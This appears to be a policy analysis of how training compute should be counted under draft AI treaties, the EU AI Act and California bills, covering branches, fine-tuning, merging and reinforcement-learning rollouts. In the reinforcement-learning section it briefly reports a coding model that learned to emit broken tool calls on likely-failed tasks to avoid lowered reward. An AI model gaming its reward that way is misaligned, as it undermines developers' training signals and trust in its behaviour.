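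On the most natural reading of the MIRI draft, this run breaks the cap, because the draft counts the operations "done" and the lost stretch was part of the same process. Erben and colleagues would count only 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP. They recommend ignoring discarded branches, meaning versions of a model that the developer abandons, because they argue that these advance the field in general rather than one model. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also leaves them out. The Commission doesn't mention restarts, but it excludes compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", which seems to cover an abandoned stretch of training.

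This reasoning is less convincing when a developer creates several branches to choose among them. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, continues it in six different ways for 8 × 10^22 FLOP each, and keeps the best. The model it keeps took 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, but all the training together took 1.08 × 10^24. The five discarded branches contributed nothing to the final parameters, but the laboratory needed them to identify the best branch.

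The Commission already accepts this argument for training data. If a developer generates 100 samples in private and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. The same logic would count all six branches. The exclusion for human lessons might still apply if an engineer studied the results and chose the branch, but it would hardly apply if a program picked the one with the highest score. The total would then depend on who chose the branch, which makes it a poor basis for a ban.

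Counting every branch of a training run overstates the model's capability, since choosing the best of six short branches helps much less than training one branch six times as long. But if the discarded branches aren't counted, an inspector has to confirm that the developer didn't later merge them into the final model or use them to produce its training data. For a treaty between parties that distrust each other, it would be safer to count everything that starts from one of the model's own checkpoints. Developers would then have to leave some room below the cap for failures.

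### Searches over many small models

A developer may also train hundreds of small models to find good settings for a large one. Suppose it trains 300 models using 5 × 10^21 FLOP each, for a total of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The MIRI draft can be read as treating a hyperparameter search as one training run or as many. It lists large hyperparameter searches as a kind of training run, which suggests that the whole search is one run. In that case, the developer should have reported the search beforehand, because its total compute passes 10^22 FLOP during the third model, and the search becomes illegal at the 201st. But the draft also says that a run optimises "an AI's parameters", and the search produces 300 separate AIs. If each AI has its own run, every run is below the reporting threshold and the developer never has to tell anyone about the search. The first reading is better because the second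 would make the draft's mention of searches redundant.

The difference also affects research. Under the MIRI draft, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. A laboratory that could divide a search into small runs could test unapproved methods on hundreds of models without an inspector seeing the code. The separate restrictions on research might still make this illegal, but they would be harder to enforce without reports of the runs.

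Even if the search is one run, it isn't clear whether its operations also count toward the total for the large model that benefits from it. Under Erben and colleagues' questions, they don't count, because the small models' parameters don't end up in the large one. The Commission excludes exploratory research that leads to more efficient training, because it helps only through what people learn. A program that runs the search and passes the best settings straight to the large run would fit that exclusion less well.

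The exception is a search in which a program repeatedly copies the parameters of the best models into the others. The selected model's parameters are then partly the result of training done on several other models, and the operations that produced those parameters should count under all three tests.

### Merging parallel branches

Developers can combine models with the same design by averaging their parameters. Averaging five models of 100 billion parameters each takes roughly 5 × 10^11 operations, which is negligible compared with training them. The combined model's training compute therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the earlier training is counted.

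Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and makes five copies of it. It trains each copy on a different subject, such as law or chemistry, with another 9 × 10^22 FLOP, and then averages the five into one model. Including the base model's training, each copy's total is 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The table gives the result under several ways of counting.

| Way of counting | Total in FLOP | Below the MIRI caps? |
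|---|---|---|
| Shared base once, plus all five branches | 1.05 × 10^24 | No |
| Full history of each branch, added up | 3.45 × 10^24 | No |
| Largest single history | 6.9 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Six separate runs | 6 × 10^23 for the base, 9 × 10^22 for each branch | Yes |

Erben and colleagues recommend the first method, the only one that counts every operation exactly once. The Commission tells developers to include the compute used to train the combined weights. It has no explicit rule for a shared base, but a developer who performed the base's 6 × 10^23 operations once would have no reason to report them five times. Under the MIRI draft, the result depends on what the parties regard as the process. If it covers everything from the base to the average, the total is 1.05 × 10^24 and the model is illegal. If each branch is a separate post-training run, all five are just below the 10^23 cap for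 such runs and are legal.

When a developer averages checkpoints from a single run, each checkpoint contains all the training of the one before it. Erben and colleagues therefore add only the new operations between checkpoints, so the total is the same as for the run without averaging.

Erben and colleagues take a different approach to what they call bootstrapped models, which are built from existing models, for instance by using them as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. They recommend counting only the component with the largest compute total. A combination of ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP, whereas the Commission's rule on integrating existing weights would apparently give 10^26. They argue that such a combination mostly draws on capabilities that its parts already had. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with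 many slightly smaller ones, but they have seen no evidence of this and prefer the simpler rule.

That is a reasonable choice for a notification duty but a risky one for a ban, which gives developers a much stronger reason to look for such a route. Its scope would also be hard to limit. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips each process part of the data and average their corrections at every step, but some methods let the groups work alone for hundreds of steps between averages. If copies that train separately and average at the end count as one copy's worth of training, a laboratory could ask for the same treatment for copies that average daily or hourly. Counting every operation once gives the same total however often the copies average.

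The Frontier Model Forum decides whether to count models' compute together by whether they were trained jointly. If a developer combines independently trained models and then trains the result further, all the compute counts toward one model. If the models only work side by side, like a chatbot and a safety filter, each has its own total. Averaging the models without further training falls between the two cases. Erben and colleagues also count models that work side by side separately, and they don't add up the compute of an ensemble, a group of models whose answers a program chooses from or combines.

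### Runs split between sites or companies

Large runs already extend beyond one facility. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were both trained across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The MIRI definition doesn't depend on location, so a process at three sites is still one run. A developer also can't avoid monitoring by linking small groups of chips at different addresses, because the draft treats chips "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster. The draft also restricts research into distributed training, which would make such arrangements easier.

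The draft treaty does not make clear which state is responsible for a training run split between countries. Each state must report runs above the Monitored Threshold by "any entity within its jurisdiction" and must not permit runs above the cap. Suppose companies in two countries each perform 6 × 10^23 operations on one model and exchange updates throughout. Together they exceed 10^24, but each government can say that the company on its territory did not. The definition favours counting the whole process. Adding a sentence that makes every state responsible for the full total of any run in which its companies take part would settle the matter.

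The Commission's guidelines count compute by provider. They treat development on the provider's behalf, such as by a contractor, as the provider's own, and apply separate rules to another company that modifies the model. *Practical Principles* counts compute by project, which would presumably include every partner in a joint effort.

### Training that never ends

The length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep them below about nine months. That limit applies to runs that produce a finished model, whereas a developer can also keep updating a model for as long as people use it. Erben and colleagues warn that continuous training makes the idea of a discrete run increasingly ambiguous.

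The MIRI draft's wording allows nightly updates to a released model to be counted either as one continuous post-training run or as a series of separate runs. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^21 operations each night. If the updates count as one run, they exceed the draft's cap of 10^23 on the 34th night. If they count separately, none reaches even the reporting threshold of 10^22, and after a year the company has performed more than 10^24 operations without reporting any of them. The duty to estimate a run's total FLOP before it starts is also hard to meet if the run has no planned end.

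Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, splitting training into nightly runs does not lower a model's total, because every update by the provider counts toward it. Combined with a ban on training above a compute limit, the rule would give each model a lifetime allowance. Once a developer had used it up, they could not train the model further and would have to train a new one from scratch. A yearly allowance would better suit products that need current information, but a model's total compute could then grow without limit. Neither draft treaty specifies which to use, so the parties would have to choose.

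### Operations that change no parameters

Answering a user's question takes a forward pass for each token but does not change the model's parameters. This ordinary use of a model is called inference, and it is not a training run under the MIRI definition. Scher and colleagues also exclude prompting, or writing instructions for a finished model, from their separate definition of methods for creating frontier models. Erben and colleagues' two questions also rule out inference as training, and the Miotti-Wasil draft presumably excludes it too.

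The texts differ more on whether evaluation counts. The Commission excludes "purely diagnostic processes", such as tests of the model's abilities and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Erben and colleagues' questions exclude tests whose results play no part in training. Evaluation may well count in the Miotti-Wasil draft, because its definition of compute includes what developers use to "validate" models, and testing is a normal part of development.

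The word "purely" matters in the Commission's rule because a developer who tests twenty checkpoints and releases the best has used evaluation to improve the product. In most runs, evaluation uses too little compute to matter, since a forward pass takes about a third of the operations of a training step on the same text, and test sets are tiny compared with training data.

Researchers also disagree about whether safety work should count. *Practical Principles* would exclude activities that serve only to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting training methods based on their purpose, since methods meant to make a model safer can also make it more capable. Their rule is better for a cap because an inspector can see that a step updates parameters but not why the developer wanted it.

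A model can give better answers if it computes for longer before replying, and a training total that leaves out inference misses this computation. Scher and colleagues recognise this and cite OpenAI's o-series models as an early sign of it. They concentrate on training because they think an agreement should come before anyone has built a model that is dangerous to run. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously dangerous to run. They argue that if the agreement came too late, governments would also have to control the use of models, which is much more intrusive.

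It is also unclear whether to count the compute a model uses to serve customers if it later trains on those conversations. Suppose a company runs a chatbot all day and trains it each night on the day's best conversations. The answers depend on the model's current state, which is a reason to count the forward passes that produced them under Erben and colleagues' second question. But the finished conversations are plain text that could train any other model, which is a reason to leave those passes out. If the passes count, the developer needs a record of which conversations it later used for training, and the model's training total depends partly on how much customers talk to it.

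## Adding fine-tuning and the compute of earlier base models

A counting rule can total the compute for each stage of training separately or add up all the compute that went into the model. The MIRI draft contains support for both methods, which give opposite answers even for ordinary models.

### Separate runs or one total

Suppose a laboratory pre-trains a model with 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP after the agreement takes effect, then post-trains it with 9 × 10^22. Scher and colleagues define pre-training as the run that first optimises a model's parameters, and post-training as "a training run executed after" it. Under Article IV, the laboratory has complied, because the pre-training run is below its cap of 10^24 FLOP and the post-training run is below its cap of 10^23. But if the limit applies to "the total operations used to train an AI", as in the notes, the laboratory has broken it, because the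 two runs total 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP.

The articles are better read as counting each run separately. The phrase about total operations comes from a passage on chip speeds, where it helps explain why a large run on unmonitored hardware would be too slow to be practical. Capping every model's total compute would also make any fine-tuning of DeepSeek-R1 illegal, because that model had already used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This is probably not the intent, since the lower cap is meant to restrict only large modifications of such models.

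Counting the total better fits the purpose of the cap, at least for new models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that pre-training and fine-tuning rely on the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. A laboratory that used all 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training would break the cap, so it makes little sense to let it comply by using the last 9% for fine-tuning on different data.

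Separate counting has a worse consequence when a developer post-trains the same model repeatedly, because the draft has no clause that adds successive post-training runs together. After pre-training with 10^24 FLOP, ten post-training runs of 10^23 FLOP each would double the total, and no article prohibits further runs. At peak speed, a thousand H100s could finish each run in about 28 hours.

Inspectors offer some protection, because either the American or the Chinese inspector can refuse a run above 10^22 FLOP. But the draft doesn't specify a cumulative total at which they should refuse. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website also has no clause for adding up compute across runs. Because that version provides for automatic approval after 30 days, an overworked agency could let a long series of runs through by accident.

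### Where pre-training ends

The MIRI draft lowers its compute cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP when pre-training ends, so the parties need to know where pre-training stops. The draft defines pre-training as training on large datasets to teach a model general patterns, before any "task- or domain-specific adaptation". Reinforcement learning also counts as pre-training if it comes before such adaptation.

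Many developers now have a stage between pre-training and post-training, called mid-training. The model still predicts the next fragment of text, but the data contains much more mathematics, code or long documents. Suppose a laboratory uses 7 × 10^23 FLOP on broad data and then 2 × 10^23 on a mixture rich in mathematics. If the second stage counts as domain-specific adaptation, it is a post-training run that uses twice the compute allowed. If it counts as pre-training, both stages belong to one run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is legal. This laboratory therefore benefits from describing its work as one run, unlike the laboratory in the earlier example, which benefits from splitting its work in two.

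A developer could also raise the share of mathematics in the training data gradually from the first day, so that adaptation has no starting point. Inspectors have access to the data and could measure this share, but the draft doesn't specify what share makes the data domain-specific.

Continued pre-training, which means resuming broad training of a finished base model, is just as hard to classify. Suppose a company trains a base model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, releases it, and a year later trains it on newer general text with another 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The second run doesn't adapt the model to a task, so it could count as pre-training. But the draft also describes pre-training as the run that "initially" optimises the parameters, which doesn't fit the second run. Depending on the reading, the company has either completed one legal pre-training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP or carried out a post-training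 run at four times the cap.

The answer would be clearer if the company had fine-tuned the model into a chatbot before resuming training. The fine-tuning would have ended pre-training, so all later training would be post-training, however general the data. Even a very small amount of fine-tuning would have this effect, which gives developers a reason to delay it.

The European Commission also describes a large pre-training run loosely, as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities. This matters much less there because the Commission adds the compute of the stages together, so the total does not depend on where one stage ends and the next begins.

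### Which models the lower cap covers

Article IV caps "any post-training run" at 10^23 FLOP. The definition of the threshold mentions models trained before the agreement only as an example, but Scher and colleagues write in the notes that the cap is "meant to apply" to these models.

The difference matters for a new model with modest pre-training and extensive post-training. Suppose a laboratory uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^23 for post-training. The total of 6 × 10^23 is below 10^24, but the post-training run exceeds the lower cap if the articles are read literally. The table compares the articles with the approach the notes suggest, which caps the total compute of new models and applies the lower cap to old ones. The last column applies a cap of 10^24 to every model's full total.

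| Training | Articles | Notes | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model: 9.5 × 10^23, then 9 × 10^22 | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| New model: 4 × 10^23, then 2 × 10^23 | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| DeepSeek-R1, then one run of 9 × 10^22 | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
| DeepSeek-R1, then five runs of 9 × 10^22 | Legal | Unclear | Illegal |

For older models, a fixed cap allows much more additional training on a small model than on a large one. At six operations per parameter per token, a cap of 10^23 FLOP would allow about 2 trillion more tokens of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, but only about 41 billion for a model with 405 billion parameters.

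Ordinary fine-tuning of a very large model may therefore be illegal. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, in which the model learns from example answers. That is about 1% of the pre-training compute but three and a half times the MIRI cap. The estimate assumes 9,000 training steps of 16,000 examples each, with 1,000 tokens per example. The figure of 16,000 is a guess based on Meta's pre-training, and the run would fit under the cap if the true number was below about 4,600.

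Post-training can also take a much larger share. Erben and colleagues estimate that it took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, which would be roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The cap would prevent anyone from repeating post-training on that scale in one run, as Scher and colleagues intend, but a developer could still split it across eight runs.

### Cumulative counting in the EU

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to "cumulative" training computation. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, includes all activities intended to improve the model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under this rule, the laboratory with 9.5 × 10^23 and 9 × 10^22 FLOP has a total of 1.04 × 10^24, whatever it calls the two stages.

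The recital's phrase "prior to deployment" leaves some doubt about whether fine-tuning after release counts. The European Commission's lifecycle rule removes that doubt for the original provider, which has to keep monitoring its compute after release. A treaty should adopt this rule without the recital's phrase, because a developer could otherwise release a model early and finish training it afterwards without counting the additional compute.

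The European Commission also counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer starts from. But when another company modifies a model, the Commission first asks whether the change is large enough to make that company a provider with its own legal duties. Its guide is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as happening "only in exceptional circumstances".

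The Commission chose a relative threshold because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the number of parameters. Training on the same extra data takes far more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed threshold, like the cap in the MIRI draft, treats them unequally.

The one-third rule determines who is responsible for a modified model, but it can leave nobody responsible for the model's full compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. The second company added only 22% of the original compute, so it doesn't ordinarily become a provider, and the first company never crossed the threshold. Neither appears to have a duty to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

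This gap would be much more serious under a treaty cap, because developers would have a much stronger reason to divide their work among several companies if the alternative were a ban. If three companies in turn each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, the final model would have about 2.2 times the original total, though each company would have stayed below the one-third mark. The Commission expects few modifications to reach that mark now and presents the rule as mainly for the future.

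### Fine-tuning in California's two bills

California's legislature has tried both a separate threshold for fine-tuning and a cumulative total. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of especially advanced systems to assess the systems' risks, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The final version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Like the MIRI draft, it set a lower threshold for later training, but at 30% of the main threshold instead of 10%.

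Pistillo and Villalobos found a gap in this design. Fine-tuning seems to have counted only if the starting model was already covered. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25 without reaching either threshold, even though the total would have been 1.8 × 10^26.

Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, closes that gap for a developer working alone. It imposes transparency duties on developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the online archive AGORA). Together, the same two stages of 9 × 10^25 operations each would exceed the threshold.

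The law is weaker when one company further trains another's base model. It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. If one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the result passes 10^26 and seems to be a frontier model. But neither company has used that much, so apparently neither is a frontier developer. The law could cover the second company only if the rule for counting the model's compute also attributes the base model's operations to that company, which is hard to reconcile with the words "the person has used".

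A treaty drafter could still borrow the sentence about fine-tuning, with two changes. The first is to delete the word "material", which could lead to disputes over whether small amounts of fine-tuning count. The second is to apply the cap to the model's total compute, regardless of who performed the operations, and prohibit any run that would take the total above the cap.

### Ignoring small amounts of fine-tuning

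Counting every operation is hard in practice. Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone, and no regulator could follow the training history of all of them.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning towards the threshold only if it exceeds 15% of the model's original training compute, either at once or in aggregate. They want to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining under another name. The figure comes from the 2022 *Chinchilla* study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which measured how a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls as training compute grows. The standard deviation of the loss was about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos take a fall of 2% as the smallest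 improvement that one can detect with 95% certainty. Using an exponent of 0.15 for the relation between loss and compute, they calculate the increase needed as

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

This calculation is weak evidence for the rule. It shows when a general improvement becomes statistically detectable, which is little help in judging when a model becomes dangerous. It also uses a law for pre-training on broad data, while fine-tuning data is chosen to improve particular skills. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% after additional training with about 2% of its original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that improved performance drastically with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute.

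The calculation also omits the constant in the *Chinchilla* formula, which is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The exponent applies only to the rest of the loss, so a 2% fall in the total would take considerably more than 15% extra compute. The 15% figure is better understood as a policy choice than as a measured boundary.

The rule handles repeated fine-tuning well. In the example with 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training, one post-training run of 9 × 10^22 FLOP is 9.5% of the original and doesn't count, so the model is legal. Five such runs add up to 47%, so they all count, and the total of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds a cap of 10^24.

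Near the 15% line, however, a small difference in fine-tuning compute can change the total a lot. A model pre-trained with 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP and fine-tuned with 1.31 × 10^23 would still count as 8.8 × 10^23. With 1.33 × 10^23 of fine-tuning, all of it would count and the model would exceed 10^24. Counting only the part above 15% would remove the jump, but would also let every model exceed the cap by more.

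Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their rule would spare small organisations, because 15% of the training compute for a model at the American threshold of 10^26 operations would cost over $15 million. That argument doesn't apply to the MIRI cap. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around $1 million, so 15% would cost about $150,000, which many universities and small companies could afford.

Erben and colleagues propose a similar exemption for record-keeping. Developers would not have to keep detailed track of operations that together take less than 20% of a model's training compute, unless the authority asked. If a developer also left these operations out of the total, a model reported at 10^24 FLOP could have used almost 1.25 × 10^24. A treaty could exempt small runs from detailed record-keeping but still require developers to include a generous estimate of those runs' compute in the total.

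### Enlarging an existing model

A developer can copy the parameters of a smaller trained model into part of a larger one and then train the larger model. In this method, called model expansion, the larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates of the saving, which ranged from 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch.

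The high end of that range is uncertain for large language models. The 76% figure comes from DeiT-B, a small image-recognition model. For GPT-2 Medium, a language model from 2019, one method saved 22.5%. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

Under the MIRI draft, the parties could disagree about whether an enlarged model is a new AI. Suppose a laboratory adds layers to DeepSeek-R1 and trains the larger model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The laboratory could call this pre-training, because no earlier run had optimised the new parameters, and the run would then be legal. An inspector could reply that DeepSeek-R1 predates the agreement and that any training on it is post-training, which would put the run at nine times the post-training cap. Including DeepSeek-R1's original training, the total is about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

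Cumulative counting prevents a developer from hiding the first model's compute, but enlarging a small model still saves compute. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, the enlarged models matched ordinary ones with about half the compute. Training the small starting model took only 1% of the total, so counting it barely reduces the saving.

They therefore recommend a lower threshold for enlarged models, at half the normal figure or, more cautiously, a fifth. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, that would be 5 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^23. Such a rule would be hard to justify for this technique alone, since many other methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could more simply leave model expansion off its whitelist of techniques.

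### Aguirre's rule for inherited compute

The *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human contain the broadest rule for earlier models. Aguirre calls all the computations that could have changed a model's output its "compute causal graph". An earlier computation counts if it could physically have affected the output, unless there is a clear reason to think it didn't.

For a fine-tuned model, Aguirre adds three amounts: the compute used to train the base model, to fine-tune it, and to prepare the fine-tuning data. The base model's compute counts regardless of who trained it, when they did so, or how many runs came in between. By the same reasoning, an enlarged model's total would include the compute of the smaller model. If a developer fine-tunes a base model in twenty ways and a person chooses the best version, the compute used to fine-tune the other nineteen doesn't count.

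The Miotti-Wasil draft probably also counts a base model's training compute toward a fine-tuned model's total, because it counts the compute "required to develop" a model, and nobody can produce a fine-tuned model without its base. But the draft does not mention earlier models, so a developer could argue that the phrase covers only the compute for the part it added.

Under Aguirre's approach, the compute available for fine-tuning a model depends on how much its original developer used. With his cap of 10^27 FLOP, a base model trained with 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP leaves 10^25 for fine-tuning, while one trained with 9.999 × 10^26 leaves only 10^23. A cap of 10^24 would make it illegal to fine-tune any existing model trained with more than that, so a treaty with a low cap would need an exception for older models.

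Aguirre's method also counts the compute of every earlier model, working backwards and stopping only "where a human has provided a significant change to the input". That limit makes sense for data, since a person who rewrites a text has replaced what the computer produced. But Aguirre does not define a significant change, and a developer might claim to have made one by editing some of a base model's parameters. A treaty should state that editing parameters never resets the count.

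### Base models of unknown compute

A developer can add a base model's compute only if the figure is known, and many companies don't publish it. If the weights are public, anyone can count the parameters, but the usual estimate also requires the number of training tokens. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission lists small language models trained on 3.3 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. Training a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP at the low end of that range and 1.7 × 10^24 at the high end, so you can't tell from the parameter count alone whether it is below a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

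The Commission has a fallback for companies that modify a model but can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute. They use a third of the relevant threshold in place of a third of the original compute. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. This treats the original model as if its compute had only just reached the threshold. The approach is cautious because a lower figure for the original model means that a smaller modification triggers duties.

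Under a cumulative cap, the same assumption would be too lenient. If the 8-billion-parameter model were counted as 10^23 FLOP, a developer could add another 9 × 10^23, even though the model's earlier training might already have used 1.7 × 10^24. A cap therefore needs a high estimate for an unknown base model, and anyone who wants to train the model further should have to prove that a lower estimate is correct.

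Separate counting has an advantage for models that predate the agreement, because the MIRI draft requires knowing only when they were created, not their past compute. But the creation date can also be disputed. A state could secretly train a base model after the agreement took effect, release it anonymously, and present it as an older model that anyone may post-train.

A register of existing models would prevent most of these disputes. When the agreement took effect, the parties could record a digital fingerprint of each known model's weights. The 10^23 FLOP allowance from Scher and colleagues could remain for registered models, but it would cover all later training in a model's history instead of resetting with each run. For new models, the parties would count all compute from the first operation. A base model that was neither on the register nor in the reports to the technical body would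 be off limits unless its owner had records showing that it took less than 10^22 FLOP to train, since runs that small never need reporting.

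## Counting reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same arithmetic as pre-training, a forward and a backward pass over existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate the text first, and the developer may throw most of it away. A count that includes only parameter updates can therefore miss most of the computation.

### From rollout to update

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for a programming model. The training program picks a coding problem, and the model makes several attempts at it. In each attempt, called a rollout, the model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it stops. The developer then scores the results. A score can come from a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, or from a grader, a general-purpose model that marks answers according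 to instructions. It can also come from a software environment that runs the new code against tests. The training program compares the scores, updates the model's parameters accordingly, and sends the new parameters to the chips that generate the next rollouts.

A dense model uses all P of its parameters for every token, so generating a token takes about 2P operations, the cost of one forward pass, and training on it takes about 6P. If the model generates G tokens and the developer trains once on a fraction f of them, the total is

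2PG + 6PfG.

Generation takes more operations than the updates when f is below one third. A grader with R parameters that processes every rollout adds at least 2RG operations.

Suppose a laboratory gives 5 million problems to a model with 100 billion parameters. The model writes eight rollouts of 10,000 tokens for each problem, or 400 billion tokens in all, and a grader of the same size reads them. The laboratory trains only on the best rollout for each problem. Generation takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP and grading takes another 8 × 10^22, but the updates take 3 × 10^22. Whether the run fits under the MIRI draft's post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP depends on which steps count.

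| Operations counted | Total in FLOP | Below 10^23? |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 3 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Updates and the rollouts kept for training | 4 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Updates and all rollouts | 1.1 × 10^23 | No |
| Updates, all rollouts and grading | 1.9 × 10^23 | No |

Many methods discard fewer rollouts. Composer 2's method, for example, also trains on poor rollouts, to make them less likely. If the laboratory trained on all eight rollouts, the updates would take 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, three times as much as generation.

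The formula leaves out the computation the model uses to process the problem and the output of its tools. It also leaves out the extra operations that relate each token to the earlier ones in long texts. Erben and colleagues advise using a more detailed formula if most training texts exceed about 100,000 tokens. Coding models can reach that range. For example, Cursor prepared Composer 2 for sequences of up to 256,000 tokens.

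### Rollouts under each text

The MIRI draft lists reinforcement learning and iterative self-play as examples of a training run but doesn't mention rollouts. The better reading counts rollouts, because the definition covers the whole process and reinforcement learning can't work without them. The mention of self-play supports this reading, since self-play consists mostly of playing games. A developer could still argue that rollouts don't count, because the definition requires optimising the parameters and only the updates do that.

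However, the way developers now organise the work gives the narrow reading some support. Cursor generated rollouts and updated the model in separate services on separate chips, so a state could claim that the rollouts were data production outside the training run. The chips generating rollouts could also receive new parameters partway through a rollout, so a single rollout might come from several versions of the model. A treaty could avoid both arguments by counting the compute for every rollout from any version of the model being trained.

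The European Commission's rule is clearer. Privately generated samples count even if the developer discards them. These samples include private rollouts, so the example run would count as at least 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates counts, so a developer could plausibly report 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

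Erben and colleagues include self-play because it depends on the model's current state, and their annex gives reinforcement learning loops as another example. It is less clear whether they would include discarded rollouts. Under the annex, developers may exclude operations whose outputs are never used to calculate an update. On that basis, the seven rejected rollouts in each group would be excluded, and the example run would count as 4 × 10^22. According to the annex, definitive guidance on reinforcement learning for reasoning would need more technical detail than developers have published.

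There are good reasons to count the discarded rollouts. The laboratory needed all eight to find the best one, and in methods that compare each score with the group's average, even a rejected rollout can affect the update. Discarding can also change what a model learns. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls. The model learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded failures did not lower its reward. If discarded rollouts did not count toward a cap, developers would also have an incentive to generate many more of them for each update.

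The other texts give less guidance. California's SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning but not its individual steps. The Miotti-Wasil draft's "compute required to develop" a system presumably covers rollouts, and Aguirre's rule covers them if they could have changed the model's output. The choice of unit also affects the count. Cursor used a 4-bit format for much of the forward pass to make generation faster. If the Miotti-Wasil draft converts everything to 32-bit operations, 8 × 10^22 operations of 4-bit generation would count as only 10^22.

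### The search in AlphaGo Zero

The updates can be a small part of the computation, as in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, a neural network picked out promising options, and a search program explored many possible continuations to find a better choice. The network then trained on the result.

Erben and colleagues estimate that producing one move through search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took about 10^11. That is a ratio of 540, though they describe it as two orders of magnitude. Counting only the training updates would leave out more than 99.8% of the computation. At the same ratio, a developer could use 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP on search before the updates reached 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft first requires a report.

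They include the search in the training total because the positions it produced were tailored to the network at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another one. They treat language models in the same way. The extra computation used to have a model write several answers and pick the best counts as training if a developer does this to produce training signals for the model, but not if a customer does it with a finished model.

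### Reward models and graders

Erben and colleagues also examine how the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 405B with direct preference optimisation, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Several models, including Tülu itself, answer a set of prompts. Another model, such as GPT-4o, rates the answers, and the developer uses the ratings to form the pairs. Training then compares the probabilities that the model assigns to these answers with those from a frozen earlier copy, the reference model.

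The estimate counts six operations per parameter per token for the model in training and two for the reference model. With 150 million tokens and 405 billion parameters, the total is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model. The average benchmark score still rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The estimate leaves out the computation used to write and rate the answers, because other developers could reuse the rated answers.

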